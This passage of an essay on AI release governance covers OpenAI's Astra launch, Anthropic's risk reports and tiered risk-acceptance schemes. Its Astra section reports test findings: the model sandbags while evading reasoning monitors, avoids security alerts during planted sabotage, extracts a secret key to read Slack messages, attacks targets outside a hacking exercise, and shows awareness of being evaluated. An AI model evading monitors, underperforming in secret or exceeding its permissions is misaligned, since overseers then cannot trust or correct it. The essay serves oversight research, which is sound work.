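OpenAI uses the same wording for each launch, changing only the product's name. It writes that the internal report informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. The published record therefore contains no evidence that the decision on Astra went to a more senior person than the decisions on Sol and Luna.

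The sentence would also be true if the chief executive had decided on Astra personally and left the other two models to a designee. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing the decision-maker's job title. It withholds some details of its safeguards because they might help attackers, but a job title would be very unlikely to help them.

The sentence is also unclear about what the advisers thought. It most naturally means that the group and the leadership both found the safeguards sufficient. But OpenAI allows its leadership to reject the group's recommendations, and the sentence could just about describe a case in which they did. "The group recommended release and the chief executive agreed" would be shorter and clearer.

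Finally, the sentence records a judgement about safeguards, which is not quite the same as accepting a risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group "assesses residual risk" before making its recommendation. The public summary does not include that assessment. It describes the disasters OpenAI has in mind for cybersecurity: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It also gives the rates at which the model refused various test requests, but not how likely OpenAI thinks any of these disasters is with the safeguards running.

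#### A new decision for a new use

OpenAI made a separate determination for dots, even though the underlying model had been public for almost four weeks. This is good practice because an acceptance covers a stated use. An agent that reads every incoming email gives strangers many more chances to trick it than a model that waits for its owner's instructions.

The appendix on dots also contains the clearest reason for accepting a particular weakness. In an automated test, none of 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. Human testers, who often posed as colleagues, found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for permission. OpenAI tightened its rules on when an agent must ask its user to confirm an action, but some vulnerabilities remained. OpenAI judged that it could launch anyway because most attacks needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or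 advanced techniques, and were often hard to repeat.

That is a real reason, but it would no longer hold if somebody published an easy and reliable attack. The appendix does not commit OpenAI to reconsidering the launch if that happens.

OpenAI should also have explained why it accepted another result. It gave the agents a series of tasks with different permissions and checked whether they stayed within the limits of each. The agents committed moderately serious breaches in 8.6% of runs when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches and notes that a reasonable user might not strongly object to the moderate ones. But the test stopped at twelve tasks, and people will use dots for months at a time.

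### What the Critical threshold changed

Astra's greater capability did lead OpenAI to add precautions before the decision. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, required it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and restricted that use at first. It also paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

OpenAI also chose the higher threshold when some of the evidence supported a lower one. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

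OpenAI's own experts got a more worrying result when they asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the public release's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take greater control of a hardened operating system.

The Critical designation is decent evidence that OpenAI did not simply choose the most convenient rating. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's findings to support a lower rating, which would have avoided some expensive safeguards and delay, though it would not have changed who was entitled to decide.

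The timing of the final decision is less clear. In a post on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release and that it was carrying out a new wave of attacks on them. It released the model two days later. The leadership may have waited for the last results before deciding, but OpenAI's account of the decision gives no date for it. A date would show whether the person who accepted the risk had seen all the evidence.

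### The weakness that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI disclosed Astra's reduced monitorability in its safety overview, and the system card gives enough detail to examine the reasons for accepting it.

One test measured how well models could control their written reasoning by asking them to write it in unusual ways, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In passages of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with as much control as Astra may be able to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning.

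In a second test, which was closer to the real danger, OpenAI told the models to do badly on purpose in an exam about hazardous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the written reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes, but less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's actual monitoring system caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that if a model tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

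Monitors do much better when the misbehaviour involves visible actions. OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's systems while doing an ordinary coding task. A specialised monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions missed almost nothing. The production monitoring system did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

#### Why OpenAI released it anyway

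OpenAI's main reason is that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, so there should be less misbehaviour for the monitors to catch. To test this, OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret key and used it to read Slack messages. The user had not explicitly permitted it to extract the key.

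OpenAI does not convert this rate into an expected number of incidents, but the calculation is simple. For a million similar tasks:

34 ÷ 54,218 × 1,000,000 ≈ 630 serious flags

Someone deciding whether to accept the risk would want a figure like this, even though a flag doesn't necessarily mean that harm occurred and customers' tasks differ from those of OpenAI's staff. They would also want an estimate of how many incidents the monitors would stop in time.

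A weakness in OpenAI's reason is that the alignment tests show only how Astra behaves while being tested. Astra's written reasoning is one of the best places to check whether it detects a test and behaves better as a result, but that reasoning has become less reliable evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this, and because Apollo had only three days for testing, it did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

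The UK government's AI Security Institute also found behaviour that OpenAI would not want. It gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. The institute cautioned that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated, so it might not behave the same way on a real network.

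When OpenAI removed every coding task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This accounts for the suspicions Astra wrote down, but not for any it did not write down. Most of the evasion occurred when testers asked for it, which also supports OpenAI's case. But in one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and only mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks.

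The decision to release Astra is defensible, but the evidence doesn't fully justify OpenAI's statement that its alignment results "make us confident" in deploying the model. OpenAI seems to have recognised part of the problem, because six days after the release it expanded the card's discussion of limitations and explained that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The person who accepted the risk needed that warning before the launch, and may have had it in the internal report.

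The caveats from Apollo and the institute are the closest thing to dissent in OpenAI's published account of the decision. They concern what the tests can prove, not whether OpenAI should have released the model. OpenAI does not mention any employee arguing for waiting.

#### A limit without a number

OpenAI writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This resembles an acceptance limit, but it has no number yet. Each model after Astra could be a little harder to monitor than the last, and no one could show that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI could set the limit using a test it already runs, for example by requiring its monitors to catch at least half of all deliberate underperformance. It plans to say more in the coming months.

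The promise also concerns further decline, so it does not help anyone decide when to reconsider Astra itself. OpenAI continues to test the model and has a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock, so it would probably learn of a serious failure quickly. But it has not said how bad a failure would have to be for the leadership to reverse its determination.

### Anthropic's changing risk levels

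Anthropic publishes a system card with each model but assesses risk more fully in separate risk reports. It expects to issue these reports every three to six months under the current version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. One report can cover several models, but Anthropic may have to rely on an older assessment when it releases a model between reports.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic says it had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new alignment properties that concerned Anthropic. The card thus gives a level of risk and a short reason, which is more than OpenAI's summary gives for Astra.

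Three weeks later, Anthropic published a new risk report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it raised the rating for risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". If the case for releasing Opus 5 depended on the old rating, someone should have checked whether the release was still acceptable. But the change may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic had already called the overall alignment risk "low" in its earlier card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the two ratings may cover different models or situations.

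The August report also disclosed that one of Anthropic's classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous requests) had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively revised its assessment of known chemical and biological threats. Anyone who relied on the classifier when approving a release during those months accepted more risk than they realised. An end date might have reopened those approvals, but no trigger could have while nobody knew about the gap.

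A report can already be out of date when it is published. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, about a month before it appeared.

### What outsiders have seen

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR examined that argument using documents Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

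METR's finding means that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about risk, not that the risk was high. It is still a more direct challenge than anything the outside testers say about Astra in OpenAI's card, because it disputes that conclusion.

In a report under the same policy, Anthropic says that its internal Stress-Testing Team can read the passages removed from the public version, that some external reviewers will also be able to, and that both will be asked whether the redactions are appropriate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, may also request an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi.

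At OpenAI, outside organisations tested Astra and its safeguards, and a few trusted ones also commented on confidential scenarios for biological attacks. This access is useful, but it concerns the evidence and does not establish that any outsider has seen a signed acceptance at either company.

Checking an acceptance record would take much less time than reviewing a risk report. A reviewer would need the signed decision, the rule authorizing the signatory to make it, and any written objections. She could then confirm that the right person signed before the launch and answered the objections. The company could let her publish that finding while keeping the technical details, and even the signatory's name, confidential.

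## Whether military-style tiers would work for frontier AI

OpenAI's rule lets the chief executive or a designee accept any residual risk, so almost any signature would pass a reviewer's check. Military-style tiers would give each level of risk its own acceptance authority, so a reviewer could see that a release signed at the wrong level broke the rule.

### The case for tiers

Tiers would protect senior people's time. Suppose a developer makes 200 changes to its products in a year, and five of them could plausibly help someone kill many people. If the chief executive signs for all 200, she can give each one little attention. If she delegates the job, those five go to her designee along with the rest. With tiers, product managers could sign for the other 195 and she would sign only for the five.

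Those five would then go to someone who can fund another safeguard, or delay or cancel the release. A head of product probably couldn't do all of that alone.

Choosing the signatory in advance also limits self-serving judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. The same incentives could lead a company that has not yet picked a signatory to look for the executive most likely to accept the risk.

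Tiers would be cheap to audit, too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance, which includes release gates and the power to override them. It rates governance audits cheapest and least disruptive to releases. Governance findings also stay valid longest, because companies seldom change their decision structures, while new jailbreaks soon make model tests outdated. To check a tier rule, an auditor would compare the rating, the signatory's title and the date with the company's policy. She would not need to understand the model, but someone else would need to have checked the rating.

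The levels have to be clear for this to work. A good test, from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is whether several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Many companies would fail this test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' published frameworks and found that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

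### A scale that starts at one death

The top severity category in MIL-STD-882E, Catastrophic, begins at one death, but frontier developers' frameworks address harms that could kill dozens or thousands of people. All of these harms would be rated Catastrophic, so who signs would depend only on their probability.

Imagine that a developer identifies two risks from a new model's first year of release and rates them with the standard's example probability ranges.

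| | Cyberattack on hospitals | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Code and risk level | 1D, Serious | 1E, Medium |
| Military acceptance authority | Program executive officer | Program manager |
| Must a user representative concur? | Yes | No |

The expected number of deaths is the same for both:

0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1

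0.0000001 × 1,000,000 = 0.1

Yet the less senior official can accept the pathogen risk alone, even though the pathogen would kill a thousand times as many people. More extreme pairs are easy to find. For example, a 9 in 10 million chance of a million deaths is rated Medium, though its expected toll of 0.9 deaths is 900 times that of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single death, which is rated High.

This matters less for most military equipment, because a falling ramp or a burning aircraft can kill only the people in or near it, while the death toll from a pathogen has no such limit.

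#### Adding severity levels

The obvious fix is to add severity levels above the current highest one, which the Department of Defense allows with formal approval. For risks with equal expected deaths to get the same risk level, a developer would have to make the probability boundaries a thousand times lower for every thousandfold increase in deaths.

| Deaths | Medium | Serious | High |
|---|---|---|---|
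| 1 | Under 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million to under 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 or more |
| 1,000 | Under 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion to under 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million or more |
| 1 million | Under 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion to under 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion or more |

The cyberattack and the pathogen are now both High.

Some regulators go further and treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total toll. The Dutch nuclear regulator, cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sets the limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people at a yearly probability of 0.00001 ÷ N². For 1,000 deaths, N is 100, and for a million deaths it is 100,000:

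0.00001 ÷ 100² = 1 in 1 billion

0.00001 ÷ 100,000² = 1 in 1,000 trillion

The cyberattack would exceed its limit by a factor of 100,000 and the pathogen by a factor of 100 million. The Dutch formula therefore ranks the pathogen as much worse. That seems right, since a country can recover from a thousand deaths far more easily than from a million.

Other industries disagree on where to set the boundaries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in 1 million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. A developer borrowing a boundary from another industry could find a precedent for almost any figure it wanted.

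A scale of deaths and dollars also misses some harms. The EU Code covers the harmful manipulation of people, and a rigged election might not kill anyone. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that harms such as discrimination are hard to estimate clearly even with qualitative scales. A developer could add a row for such harms to its severity table, but somebody would have to decide how many deaths to treat as equal in severity to a stolen election.

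#### Letting severity alone decide

Alternatively, a developer could choose the signatory by severity alone, so that any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths would go to the top tier. A larger disaster would then always need a signature at least as senior as a smaller one, and nobody could avoid top-tier sign-off by lowering a probability estimate from one in a million to one in two million.

Nearly every release might go to the top tier, because an imaginative analyst can connect almost any capable model to mass deaths. To avoid this, the developer needs a way to tell which scenarios are plausible, and its capability thresholds could provide one. These thresholds don't measure residual risk, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates and recommends relying more on the tests for now.

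Under such a rule, OpenAI's September 2026 launches would have needed signatures from two tiers. Astra and dots, which were at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, would have gone to the top tier, and Sol and Luna, which were at High, to the tier below.

A developer with excellent safeguards would still need a signature at the highest level. This drawback is tolerable because the claim that the safeguards are excellent is the part of the case that most needs sceptical review.

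### Probabilities that nobody can check

The extended table asks a developer to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk. Experience can't supply that precision. If people used powerful models for four years without a disaster that killed a million people, the true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as:

3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 disasters per year

(The 3 comes from a standard approximation for events that have not yet happened.) It would take 30 million years without a disaster to show this way that the rate is below 1 in 10 million per year.

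Developers must therefore rely on expert judgement and on models of how harm could occur. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of its proposal. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might attack. Ziosi and colleagues report that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control over a model.

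Estimates still have some value despite these difficulties. An analyst can break an attack into steps, measure how much a model helps with some of them and ask experts about the rest. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyber risk. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from loss of control. It could therefore test a tier system on its own figures, although it published no overall estimate for Astra.

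The military's rule for software raises the risk level when a programme skips required analysis, which suggests a better way to handle ignorance. An AI developer could list the work it must finish before a release may stay in a lower tier. The list might include attacks on the safeguards, tests with the best available tools, and at least two weeks for outside testers. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, so this rule would have sent the decision up a tier. An auditor can check how long testers had, but not the accuracy of a one-in-a-million probability estimate.

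The rule has to require specific tasks that people can finish. If it required certainty, critics could reply that every release would end up in the top tier, because evidence about a new kind of danger is always incomplete. The drawback of relying on tasks is that a developer could complete all of them and still miss a danger that none was designed to find.

### Who signs above the chief executive

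OpenAI's chief executive can already accept any risk, so a tier for the gravest risks would have to either forbid the chief executive from delegating the decision or give it to somebody above the chief executive. Forbidding delegation is the easier change. Meta's framework gives acceptance to the Chief AI Officer, so Meta could reserve the gravest risks for its chief executive.

Only the board or an outside body ranks above a chief executive. Campos and colleagues value the board because it is the only body in a company that both oversees senior management and is specifically tasked with looking further ahead. But in their scheme the board supervises the people who decide. If the directors accepted the risk themselves, nobody in the company would supervise that decision. The directors also get most of their information from the executives.

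A better arrangement is for the chief executive to accept the risk and a board committee to concur. One person then remains answerable, and the launch can't go ahead until the directors have reviewed it. OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee its board a review before launch.

An outside body would be more independent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* includes the option of requiring a developer to notify its board or regulator when its estimated risk crosses a threshold. The board or regulator could then have a veto, or its permission could be required. A regulator earns nothing from the launch and may know more about likely attackers. But it would need staff who could judge the evidence quickly, and a slow regulator could delay safeguards and useful products along with dangerous ones. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model, but the Code doesn't require the Office's permission for release.

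#### When no signature is enough

A developer can also deal with the shortage of ranks by setting a limit above the top tier, beyond which no one may accept a risk. Many industries combine two thresholds. Above the upper one, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the organisation must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which is the test that British duty holders apply.

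Researchers disagree about how firm such a limit should be for AI. Campos and colleagues want development to stop whenever controls can't keep risk below the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that risk estimates should only inform decisions, because they are still too unreliable to settle them alone. Campos and colleagues partly agree, describing the link between a model's test scores and real-world risk as challenging to establish.

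Tiers work better than a limit when risk estimates are poor. If a developer overestimates a risk under tiers, the decision goes to someone more senior than necessary, whereas under a limit the developer has to cancel a useful product. Developers could therefore adopt tiers now, with rough estimates, and tighten the limit as the estimates improve. But a limit, unlike tiers, can stop a launch that both the chief executive and the board want.

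Underestimates are dangerous under either system, and managers have a reason to produce them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests, as one remedy, dividing the estimate between assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance that an attacker obtains a pathogen, and another the chance that the attacker succeeds in releasing it. Because neither assessor controls the final figure, it is harder for one person to push it below a boundary.

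### The people around the signatory

Published proposals for AI companies focus more on the people around the decision than on the rank of the person who makes it. Campos and colleagues propose that a senior manager be responsible for each major risk and that a committee of senior managers make the main decisions. A chief risk officer would advise and challenge these managers but make no risk decisions. Internal auditors would report to the board's audit committee, so that the managers they audit could not control them.

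This follows a common model of corporate governance called the three lines. The first line is the managers who take risks, the second is specialists who advise and challenge them, and the third is internal audit. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) is an early application of the model to AI. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warns that senior management can capture the auditors, that audits add friction, and that they help only if the auditors can spot what is wrong.

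The scheme that Campos and colleagues propose has two gaps. The chief risk officer can challenge a decision but has no stated power to block it, which makes the role weaker than that of NASA's technical authorities. The scheme also doesn't set the rank required to accept each level of risk, although it includes a process for escalating decisions when risk levels change. Adding tiers and a concurrence requirement would fill these gaps without replacing the rest of the scheme.

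Most companies had little of this structure in 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve developers at zero on whether they had an executive risk officer, and seven at zero on internal audit. Anthropic came closest to having a risk officer, with a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duties include approving training and deployment decisions, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this person makes the decisions or challenges them. Developers did better on rules for deciding whether to proceed, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Even there, the researchers couldn't tell who made the final decision or could veto it.

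These scores measure only what companies wrote down, and OpenAI, for one, has since published another framework. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with the scoring paper, so a company with a different but sensible structure could score badly.

Encouragingly, though, a company that copied the best governance practice from each of its rivals would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. That gap was wider than in any other area the researchers examined. They suggest that governance can borrow from established industries, while some of the methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. A developer can decide who must sign before those methods exist.

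A tier rule built from these parts could fit on one page:

| Situation | Who accepts | Who must concur |
|---|---|---|
| The model has reached no capability threshold, and all required tests are complete | Head of product | Nobody |
| The model has reached a threshold, or a required test is incomplete | Chief executive, who may not delegate | Chief risk officer |
| The model has reached the highest threshold, or could plausibly contribute to more than 1,000 deaths | Chief executive, who may not delegate | Chief risk officer and a board committee |
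| The residual risk exceeds the acceptance limit | Nobody | Not applicable |

If a release fits several rows, the lowest one applies. The rule uses a probability only in the last row, where the developer needs one to compare the risk with its limit. Someone independent of the launch must still decide which thresholds the model has reached. The rule also covers only one release at a time, so someone would have to separately accept the total risk from all releases. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often lack a method for doing that, partly because it is unclear how to add a cyberattack's cost to an erosion of public trust.

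### Who could consent for the public

Everyone in that table works for the developer or sits on its board. The US military asks a representative of the people exposed to a Serious or High risk to concur. A frontier model may expose everyone in the world to risk, and nobody represents them. NASA's Administrator consents on the public's behalf, but a chief executive who did the same would have a more obvious conflict of interest.

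Individual consent can't justify accepting the risk from frontier AI. It is one of several recognised grounds for accepting a risk, and it works when a few people face a danger they understand. But among eight billion people, somebody will always refuse, so requiring everyone's consent would forbid every release, however safe.

Some regulators infer consent from behaviour, such as the risks people accept when they drive. But a driver chooses the trip and benefits from it, while a hospital patient has not chosen to let strangers use a model that can attack the hospital's network.

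A limit on each person's risk offers less protection than it seems to. Many regulators cap an individual's risk of death at 1 in 1 million per year. Suppose a model has a 1 in 200 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and everyone on Earth is equally likely to be a victim. Each person's risk is:

0.005 × 1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000006, or about 1 in 1.6 million per year

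The model passes with an expected toll of 5,000 deaths a year, so the public also needs a limit on the size and probability of whole disasters.

Campos and colleagues propose that regulators set that limit through "democratically legitimate processes", and that developers consult the public until regulators do so. People would then consent to a general level of risk, much as they do in aviation, instead of to each release. This is the most practical of the proposals. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports it, arguing that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies when the harm falls on people outside the company.

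Consultation by a company is much weaker than a regulator's limit, because the company can launch despite objections. Even a regulator's limit would leave many people out of the decision. If Americans set the limit for an American model, people in Brazil would face the same risk from a pathogen without having had a vote.

For the top tier, a government could also appoint a public representative whose concurrence the chief executive would need. To match the military's rule, the representative would have to be the chief executive's peer in standing, see the full evidence and receive no pay from the company. In the invented case of Heron 5, she could have asked why the company refused to limit the release to vetted organisations. She would have to keep many details secret from the public, who could not easily judge how well she represented them. She would also have to speak for people whom a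 refusal would harm, including patients at the small hospitals that were using the model to repair their own networks.
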